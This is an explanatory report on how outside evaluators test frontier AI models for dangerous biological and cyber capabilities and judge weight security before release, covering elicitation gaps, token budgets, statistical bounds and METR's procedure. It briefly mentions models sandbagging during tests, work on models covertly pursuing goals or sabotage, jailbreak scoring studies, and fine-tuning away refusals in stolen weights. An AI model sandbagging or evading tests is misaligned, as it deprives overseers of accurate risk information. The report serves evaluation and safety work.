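# Third-party testing of dangerous capabilities and model-weight security as conditions for releasing an AI model

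## Background: releases, outside evaluators and the two questions they are asked

In third-party testing, an organisation outside an AI company examines the company's model, often before it is used more widely. When a model is powerful enough to help someone do serious harm, the outside evaluators need to find out what determined people could get it to do and who can access the files that make it up. They answer the first question by testing the model and the second by examining the company's computers, staff and procedures. A release condition sets a requirement based on these answers, and the company must show that it meets this requirement before a given kind of release goes ahead.

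### Weights, and what a copy gives its holder

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. When a user types a request, software converts the text into numbers, combines these with the weights, layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are set during training, when a program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. Training a leading model takes a large data centre and a great deal of money, and produces a set of files that can be copied.

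*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, distinguishes between a model and a system. The model is the trained network, including its weights and its architecture (the plan for how the numbers fit together). A company builds a system by adding a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters to the model. The same model can be used in many systems with quite different risks. Someone who steals the weights gets the model but not the system around it. The thief still needs suitable chips and competent engineers, but avoids the cost of training. They can then run the model, inspect it, or fine-tune it (train it further on material they choose), as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert say anyone can do with openly published weights.

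That last ability matters most for safety. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the same weights that all other training adjusts, so further training can undo the refusals. The other safeguards on a commercial model (filters on requests and answers, checks on account holders, monitoring for suspicious use) run on the company's servers and are not part of the model's files.

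### Four forms of release

Release means making a model available to anyone beyond the team that built it, so it starts well before a public launch.

The narrowest form of release is internal use, in which a company's own staff and automated tools work with the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than forty authors from evaluation groups, universities and think tanks, counts this as deployment and points out that a model can do harm without reaching an outside customer. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, takes a similar view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), and warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

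The next stage is release to selected partners. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a handful of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium called Daybreak, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). OpenAI first opened its GPT-5.6 Sol model to only roughly 20 customers, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Brundage and colleagues note that chosen customers sometimes get versions with fewer guardrails. When that happens, an outsider who tests only the public product never sees the riskiest version in use.

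With hosted access, the public can use the model only by sending requests to the company's servers. The company keeps the weights, sees the traffic and can close an account or withdraw the whole model. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without handing over the weights, which gives customers more room to change the model's behaviour than a chat window does.

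The widest form of release is publishing the weights for anyone to download. A company cannot undo this, because it cannot reach the copies. Open models also trail the best closed ones by less than they used to. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

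### Dangerous capabilities, threat actors and thresholds

In a release decision, a capability counts as dangerous if someone could use it to deliberately cause harm on a large scale. The two usual examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both were already among the priorities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025.

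A model can help someone grow a pathogen by giving instructions, troubleshooting and coaching, but that person must still do the physical work. Evaluators therefore want to know the uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as an internet search. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled, and the US standards agency NIST has a draft guide to evaluating it open for public comment until 22 February 2027. In a cyberattack, by contrast, the model may do much of the work itself. Evaluators give it a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and set it to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", inside a target computer system. A program can then score the result.

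Neither ability is purely harmful. Defenders can use the same skill as attackers to find flaws and then repair them, and OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at defence than at carrying out attacks. People also disagree about what to compare a model with. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and told reporters that the model posed no risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. On that view, a release matters only for what it adds to the help already available. The comparison is sensible, but each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small additions could each pass even if together they made a large one.

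How dangerous a model's ability is depends on who is using it. Clear step-by-step coaching might greatly increase what a novice can do but add nothing for a state weapons laboratory. A threat actor profile describes the skill, money, time and access of the person or group whose misuse worries the evaluator. When the profile describes a novice, the AI Security Institute suggests using prompts that show inexperience, perhaps taken from recorded sessions with real novices. When the profile describes a well-funded group, the institute puts more specialised effort into drawing out the model's abilities.

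A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become necessary. The AI Security Institute's ideal is to tie each threshold to a set of tests and decide beforehand which results would count as crossing it, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the score. One test is rarely enough. The institute found that performance varied greatly between different areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area does not show that a model is harmless in the others. A low score may also reflect a weak test. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what others could draw out with more effort or better methods. Because of this gap, a model can score below a threshold that it is capable of crossing.

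### Why each assessment depends on the other

Suppose evaluators find that a hosted model could give a trained biologist real help towards a weapon, but that the company's safeguards block nearly every attempt to get that help. Releasing the model to the public then looks defensible, but only while nobody else has the weights. Someone who stole them could get the same help without the safeguards, because the filters and account checks run on the company's servers and further training can undo the model's refusals. A company therefore needs stronger weight security when evaluators find a dangerous ability, however well its safeguards performed. RAND, an American research institute, grades weight security in five levels by the strength of attacker that each should withstand.

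An inspector who confirms that a company guards its weights only moderately well also cannot say whether this is good enough without knowing what the model can do. If thorough testing found no dangerous abilities, a theft would be mainly a commercial loss, unless the model had dangerous abilities that nobody tested for. If testing found extensive dangerous abilities, the same protection might be a reason to stop the release. Once weights are published, security can no longer protect them, so the decision to publish depends almost entirely on the capability tests.

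The two questions arise at different times. Weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them, which may be months before any customer sees the model, so a condition that applied only at public launch would leave that period uncovered. If open models continue to match closed ones within four to seven months, keeping a closed model's weights secret gives defenders about that long before a model with similar hacking ability is free to download. That may be enough time to repair many of the flaws the model can find, but it would not prevent others from eventually getting the ability.

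Testing can itself weaken security, because outsiders need access to a model to examine it closely, and every additional person or computer with access is another possible route to a leak. Hurel and colleagues list model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials among the risks of giving evaluators access. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, and evaluators then lack the information they need to test the model properly.

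### Evaluating, verifying and auditing

People in the field often use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues offer definitions that keep them apart:

- **Evaluation** is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or system, or of the organisation that runs it. Testing whether a model can break into a practice network is an evaluation.
- **Verification** is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. If a company states that only a certain number of employees can copy its weights, an outsider who examines the access records is verifying the claim.
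- **Assessment** is the general word for either activity or both together.
- **An audit** is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can rely on the result.

A frontier AI audit, as they define it, combines evaluation with verification, applies to companies whose models are at most about a year behind the best, and relies on deep access to non-public information. It covers the whole company because testing a model would not reveal whether the company stored its weights carelessly or ignored its own safety staff.

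The authors also grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The authors recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the top two are not yet feasible. They place the best current practice at level one, and give a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as an early example. This is slightly at odds with their statement elsewhere that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. Several of the authors also work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the demand for them.

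An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it described and reported them honestly, but the tests may still have missed what the model can do. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute judged the science of evaluation too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It described these evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

### Who the evaluators are, and who decides

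The outside evaluators are few, and include non-profits, government bodies and specialist firms. METR, an American non-profit that carried out the sabotage review, is best known for measuring how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, assessed 30 models in its first two years. Its American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official term for AI, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported in September. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new name and describes voluntary agreements with developers and a focus on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Among the more specialised firms and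 non-profits, Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity, SecureBio on biology, and Apollo Research on models that covertly pursue their own goals.

Developers still decide most releases themselves. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, companies took part in outside testing voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts, and could influence its timing, its scope and what became public. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Government bodies are not much better placed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute waited 17 days before the Trump administration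 reversed course.

The main exception to company control came from the Trump administration. Anthropic withdrew its two models in June under government orders, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Yet in the executive order he signed on 2 June, Trump made testing voluntary and expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance for models, according to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to trusted partners. The threshold for which models qualify is classified, and Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the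 director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

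## How elicitation tests differ from standard benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks run and scored in a fixed way, and people mostly use it to rank models. Every model gets the same prompts, tools and time limits, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. An evaluator who wants to know whether one model is dangerous needs a different design, because the people who might misuse it will not keep to a standard procedure. The evaluator starts from a threat actor profile and puts more and more effort into improving the model's performance, until it stops improving or the effort exceeds what that actor could manage.

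| | Standard benchmark | Elicitation test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rank models or track progress | Find the most that a given threat actor could get from one model |
| Tasks | A fixed set that separates strong models from weak ones | Stand-ins for the steps towards a particular harm |
| Prompts and tools | The same for every model | Whatever works best for this model, within the actor's means |
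| Budget | One cap, set for cost and comparability | Raised until the score levels off or the actor's money runs out |
| Refusals | Usually count as failures | Removed as far as possible, for example with a helpful-only model |
| Costly error | Ranking models in the wrong order | Missing an ability that the actor could bring out |

The same tasks can serve as a standard benchmark or an elicitation test. To track progress in hacking, the AI Security Institute (AISI) limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt on a suite of short tasks. The limit makes comparisons between models fair, but the results are a poor guide to what someone with a larger token budget could do.

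A benchmark score reflects both what a model can do and what it refuses to do. If a model refuses a question about pathogens and the benchmark marks the answer wrong, the score doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolds available. It also calls for fine-tuning the model in these tests if the company plans to release the weights.

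The last row of the table affects how companies word their decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. Under its framework, a model at the critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had not shown that Astra reached that level, but it warned the public because it could not show that Astra fell below it.

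### Why the result is a lower bound

Let S(m, b) be the share of tasks a model solves when someone uses method m (the prompts, tools, scaffold and any further training) and budget b. An evaluator tries several methods and reports the best:

R(b) = the highest S(m, b) among the methods tried.

The threat actor may know methods that the evaluator did not try. S\*(b) is the highest score that any method available to the actor would produce. If the actor could also use every method the evaluator tried, S\*(b) is at least R(b). The elicitation gap is S\*(b) − R(b).

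Suppose a model solves 12% of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 25% with standard tools and 40% with a scaffold built for the job. The evaluator reports 40%. A better scaffold could raise that figure, but no failed method can lower it, because the method that reached 40% still exists. (This holds for a method's true success rate. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to flatter the model, so a careful evaluator picks the method on practice tasks and scores it on fresh ones.)

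The choice of method can greatly change a model's score. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which one model's pass rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. An evaluator who used one of the weaker scaffolds would have badly underrated that model.

OpenAI's framework calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" of a model's ability. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees but objects that the purpose of the tests is to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, because a high score can establish that a model is dangerous, but a low score helps to clear it only if someone can also argue that the elicitation gap is small.

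### What "this model cannot" assumes

If a company sets a capability threshold at a score of T, it needs to show that S\* is below T, but it has measured only R. It must therefore defend an upper limit on the gap between R and S\*, which takes assumptions that the test itself does not supply. *Safety Cases* (2024) and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) spell out most of these assumptions in their work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

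Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they test it on substitute tasks. The results support a safety argument only if a model that fails the substitutes would also be unable to do the real thing. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the least demanding route to harm first, for example whether a model lets a technical person with no security training work as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model cannot do that, harder routes are less of a worry. This works only for attacks that someone has thought of. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the argument.

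The evaluators must also be at least as good as the people they stand in for, both at thinking of harmful strategies and at getting the model to carry them out. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* compares the two groups by labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists likely to try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The same team cannot match the combined labour and skill of all the researchers and hobbyists who experiment with an openly published model, although it can read whatever methods they publish.

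A further assumption is that the model is not holding back, since sandbagging would widen the gap even if the evaluator's technique were sound. The last assumption is that conditions stay as they were during the test, although scaffolds and methods of further training improve. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test and tighten access if the result gets worse. It cannot tighten access after publishing the weights, so Goemans and colleagues say that an argument for open release needs more foresight.

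Ruling out a harmful capability may be easy for a weak model and an unskilled actor. In general, though, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not sufficient to do so. It gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when requests came in an unusual form, which people discovered only after its release.

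### How scores rise with computing

The part of the elicitation gap that comes from stopping too early is fairly easy to measure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study published by AISI in June, held the method nearly constant and varied the inference compute budget. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training.

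The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one condition it was told whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other only that its answer had been saved. Token budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run, and a model could submit up to 999 answers. When its record of earlier work grew too long, the software replaced older parts with a summary. The researchers added existing data from two hacking tests: 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten models and up to 50 million tokens, and a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with five models and up to 100 million tokens. The study covered 12 models in total.

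For every run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. They scored the run as zero at budgets below that number and gave it its best score at all other budgets. Averaging over all runs gives a curve of performance against token budget, which is S(m, b) with m fixed. The table compares the average score at each benchmark's usual budget with the average score at the study's cap.

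| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

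The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks. Evaluators already give software benchmarks generous budgets, so the small gains there do not show that computing matters little. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported a rise of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the small usual budget.

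McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models' scores on capture-the-flag hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. They counted a curve as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that measure, two of the five models tested on The Last Ones had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview levelled off near the top. A flat curve is good evidence that more tokens will not raise the score with the same method, but a different scaffold might.

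AISI also expresses hacking ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure must be partly extrapolation, because AISI gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, but the direction of the change is well supported. Long tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts them off first. No model finished The Last Ones, which is roughly 20 hours' work for an expert, with less than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Over the past year's releases, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a chart with a low fixed cap understates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

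Testing a model with a token budget large enough to show its full capability is expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, but a full evaluation needs several runs on each of many tasks. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go to runs with little chance of success. The budget that gives the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for estimating what an attacker with many targets would pay. An attacker who needs to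 break into only one place might spend much more per attempt.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report ability as a function of inference compute, fully describe the rest of the procedure, and compare models at the same budgets across a wide range. The case for this is strong when the results inform a release decision. AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, the model would pass if tested only at 2 million tokens but could fail if tested up to 50 million. Plotting scores against compute also lets readers find the score at the budget they expect a particular actor to have, and see whether scores were still rising when the test ended.

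The study behind these curves used one simple scaffold throughout and describes its results as a conservative lower bound. The scoring is generous in one respect, though, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. That is reasonable for hacking, where an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but it would be less so for laboratory advice, where a novice given five answers may not know which is correct.

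### What the research literature understates

Ordinary academic papers are likely to miss even more than single-budget tests by specialists do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first posted in May and revised in September, measured how far the models tested in such papers lag behind the best available. It searched 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other applied areas. It then compared each paper's best model with the best model available at the time of testing, using an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 is set at 150.

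The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. On the audit's scale, one major generation of models is about 12 points. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests, so the authors assumed a date 180 days before publication for the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. With other assumed delays, the median ranged from 3.83 to 14.84 points.

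The audit's findings on reporting do not depend on those dates. Of papers that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on. Of papers that tested models capable of using tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to any. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. When such an abstract reports that AI fails at some task, the result may come from an old model tested with its most useful features turned off.

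Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would change with a current model. They also studied everyday uses of AI, not weapons or cyberattacks. Still, their results are a good reason not to accept a published finding that a model failed a test as evidence about a model awaiting release, unless the paper reporting it gives the model's version, the date and the full set-up.

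### What a run of failures leaves possible

Suppose an evaluator uses a good method and a large budget, and the model fails every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attempts without a success, the success rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. It could also be zero, because 1% is an upper bound and not an estimate.

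Even a 1% success rate matters when many people try. If 100 users each made one attempt at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. With 1,000 attempts, about ten would succeed. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts is below 5%, an evaluator would need to see nearly 600,000 failures in a row.

Real tests of long tasks have far fewer attempts. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times per task in each condition. The shortcut is too rough for numbers that small, but the exact formula shows that five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, and ten failures in ten attempts with one as high as 26%. At about $10 a run, 300 attempts at one hacking task would cost about $3,000, so evaluators could afford to run more attempts on the few tasks that matter most.

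The formula also assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If a tool was set up wrongly, 300 runs may all fail for that reason, and the evaluator learns little more than from a single run. Ten runs at each of 30 tasks provide less evidence than one run at each of 300 tasks. The bound applies only to the method tested, however many times the evaluator repeats it.

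Requests also differ in how often they get dangerous help. If one request in 1,000 always gets it and the rest never do, an evaluator who tries 300 at random has a 74% chance of finding none that work. The average success rate is 0.1%, so the 1% bound holds for the average. But users do not pick requests at random. Once one person finds a request that works, others can copy it and succeed every time.

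Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate this tail. They assign each request i its own probability pᵢ of producing the harmful output, so the chance of at least one harmful output from n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 10,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The researchers measured these probabilities directly, so they learned something from each request even when the model refused. They took the ten highest probabilities in tests of 100 to 1,000 requests and extended the trend to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

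That is much more useful than a count of failures, but it assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests and that users do not adapt to what they see. Determined attackers do adapt, so the calculation can underestimate their chance of success. Among casual users, it can overestimate the chance that anyone succeeds, because it treats their attempts as independent. If most of them lack the same piece of knowledge, they will tend to fail together.

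### Whether heavy elicitation overstates the risk

Some critics think such extensive elicitation exaggerates the danger, because few people who might misuse a model have a specialist team, a purpose-built scaffold and millions of tokens to use on each attempt. They are partly right, since R is a lower bound on S\* only if the actor could have used the evaluator's methods. An expert's best score may be far higher than any a novice could reach.

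Riegler and colleagues built a software pipeline around a very small model, with hand-made components for finding and checking software flaws. The pipeline found all nine flaws that they had planted in a target program. Without those components, the same model did not confirm any of the nine by crashing the program, though it identified the right line of code for two. Most of the ability came from the people who built the pipeline, so crediting the score to the model alone would have been badly misleading.

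In their other experiment, which concerned scoring, they aimed 225 automated attempts to get harmful content at each of two models and had another model judge the answers. The judge rated 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge rated 61% as successful and the reader 46%. The exact numbers are less reliable because only one person read the answers and kept no record of individual decisions. Two automated graders using a published scoring guide put Claude at about 5% and 12%, well below the original judge's 40%.

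Evaluators can fix the scoring problem by having qualified people read the answers that count. The problem of borrowed skill is harder, because someone who builds a good scaffold can publish it, and a novice can then run it without understanding it. Prices also fall, so people can later afford large budgets that were out of reach when the evaluator ran the test. A test limited to what a novice can manage today may therefore be out of date within months, particularly if the company is about to publish the weights.

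It is better to keep the expert result and state what it took to get it. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at the high end of a compute curve indicate what well-resourced actors could do, and results at the low end indicate what everyone else could do. Evaluators can treat scaffolds the same way by reporting scores with public tools alongside scores with custom ones. Measuring how much a real novice would gain requires separate trials with people.

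## How an evaluator runs an elicitation test, step by step

The usual procedure for an elicitation test comes from guidelines that METR published in 2024. METR wanted to estimate what a model could do with moderate elicitation effort, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator gives the model basic tools and training, examines its failures, and fixes those that are easy to fix. Failures that nobody knows how to fix count as limits on the model's ability. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

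Government institutes have since added to the method. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's own researchers. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' testing bodies, published *Best Practice*, which advises third-party evaluators. An evaluator can use it to get a sound score on automatically scored tests, but it doesn't cover tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps) or how to interpret results, including what a score means for a release.

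### Choosing the actor, the budget and the tasks

The evaluator begins by choosing a threat actor profile. UK AISI distinguishes threat actors by how well they can apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing they can afford. Knowing the subject helps people write good prompts and recognise good answers.

This choice determines which methods the evaluator may use. The example protocol that accompanies METR's guidelines is for AI systems that can carry out a harmful task from start to finish. Whoever runs such a system may have stolen the weights, so the evaluator trains the model further, as a thief could. METR warns that this protocol would not catch a model that is dangerous because of the advice it gives people, for instance on how to make an engineered pathogen.

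METR's rule is to let the model spend at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. If a task takes a programmer four hours at $100 an hour, the model gets at least $800 of computing. The evaluator can't always wait for the score to level off. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found no plateau, so in such tests the evaluator has to stop at what the threat actor could afford.

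The evaluator then divides the tasks into a development set, for trying out improvements, and a test set, for the reported score. If the evaluator adjusts prompts until the model solves particular tasks, the prompts become partly fitted to those tasks, so the score on them no longer shows how the model would do on others. METR suggests using its public tasks for development and its unpublished ones for the test.

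The international network recommends splitting the tasks three ways: two to five for experimenting by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at until then. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. This is important for dangerous capabilities, where tasks are expensive to write. With AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the split would leave 14 to 21 for the final score, each worth five to seven percentage points. METR expects evaluators to write extra development tasks, which would let them keep more of the existing ones for the test.

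UK AISI's checklist also includes a baseline, a chosen type of analysis and a pilot study. The baseline is the model's score with a plain set-up, and the researchers measure each improvement against it. The network also recommends preparing the experiments and a draft report before the model arrives. That makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, and saves time if access lasts only a few days.

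### Preparing the model

At a minimum, METR wants the model to have training in following instructions, using tools and working towards a goal over many steps. The scaffold should let it reason in writing, run commands and see the results, and keep track of a long task when its record of earlier work no longer fits in its input. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that performs best. (How much of this an outsider can do depends on whether the company provides fine-tuning and a helpful-only model.)

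The evaluator has to test different scaffolds to find the best one. In experiments from March 2024, METR (2024) found that two well-known open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own very simple agent running the same model. When METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI's Codex scaffold also seemed to do considerably worse than METR's. METR could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, but the difference was large enough to suggest that a developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for a test.

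Faults in how a company serves a model can also lower the model's score. The network advises comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. In the same evaluation, eight days after METR first received access, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected most of its reported results after that warning and sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

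The network wants evaluators to record every change, why they made it and what effect it had. In its account of a joint exercise on testing agents, AISI justifies such care by noting that small changes in method had greatly altered the results of earlier exercises. UK AISI also has its researchers report techniques that did not help. This stops colleagues from repeating them and helps anyone judging the elicitation gap. If ten serious attempts to improve a score all failed, the remaining gap is probably smaller than if the evaluator had made only one.

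### Sorting the failures

A pass rate cannot show why a model failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's practice, notes that a pass rate can conceal both software bugs and poor elicitation. Evaluators therefore read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did during a run. METR sorts the failures into three classes.

| Class | Meaning | Examples | Treatment |
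|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small, general fix would remove the failure, so it says little about ability | The model refuses; the software cuts off the instructions; the model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix it, even on the test set |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or loses track of earlier information | Try to fix it on the development set; on the test set, let it stand |
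| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or work on it during development and then let it stand |

An evaluator who finds a spurious failure on the test set can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the run and continue from that point, or count the failure as a success. Counting it as a success can be reasonable because a threat actor could make the same small repair.

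According to METR, one sign that a model's failure is spurious is that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could notice and correct it. Another is that the failure recurs, mostly in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how difficult tasks are, a little training could remove the habit. But if it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, it probably has poor judgement, which METR would count as a real failure.

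The tradeoff class guards against fitting the set-up to individual tasks. Suppose the model's web browser fails to display part of a page that the model needs. If the repair is special code for that one website, it will not help elsewhere, so METR classes the failure as a tradeoff even though it looks like a bug.

The evaluator works through the development set repeatedly, fixing the most important causes of failure each time. METR lets them stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. Five is only a practical limit, and an evaluator who defines failure types very narrowly will reach it sooner.

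METR had no experimental proof that the three classes were distinct or behaved as it expected. The lines between them also move as tools improve. In 2024, METR gave trouble compressing a long task's history to fit the model's input as an example of a real failure. Two years later, McFadyen and colleagues used software that did this automatically, in a scaffold they described as simple. A test report may therefore count a failure as real even though users can fix it before the next model comes out.

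### How a reviewer checks the sorting

A company that wanted a low score could label refusals and bugs as real failures. To prevent this, METR proposes that a third party read the transcripts from the test set. Every failed run should come with a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer then looks for an accepted reason to let the failure stand:

- it was real or a tradeoff;
- it had never appeared on the development set;
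- the evaluator had tried to fix it there without success, or had found a fix that did not carry over to the test set;
- it remained after the evaluator had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure.

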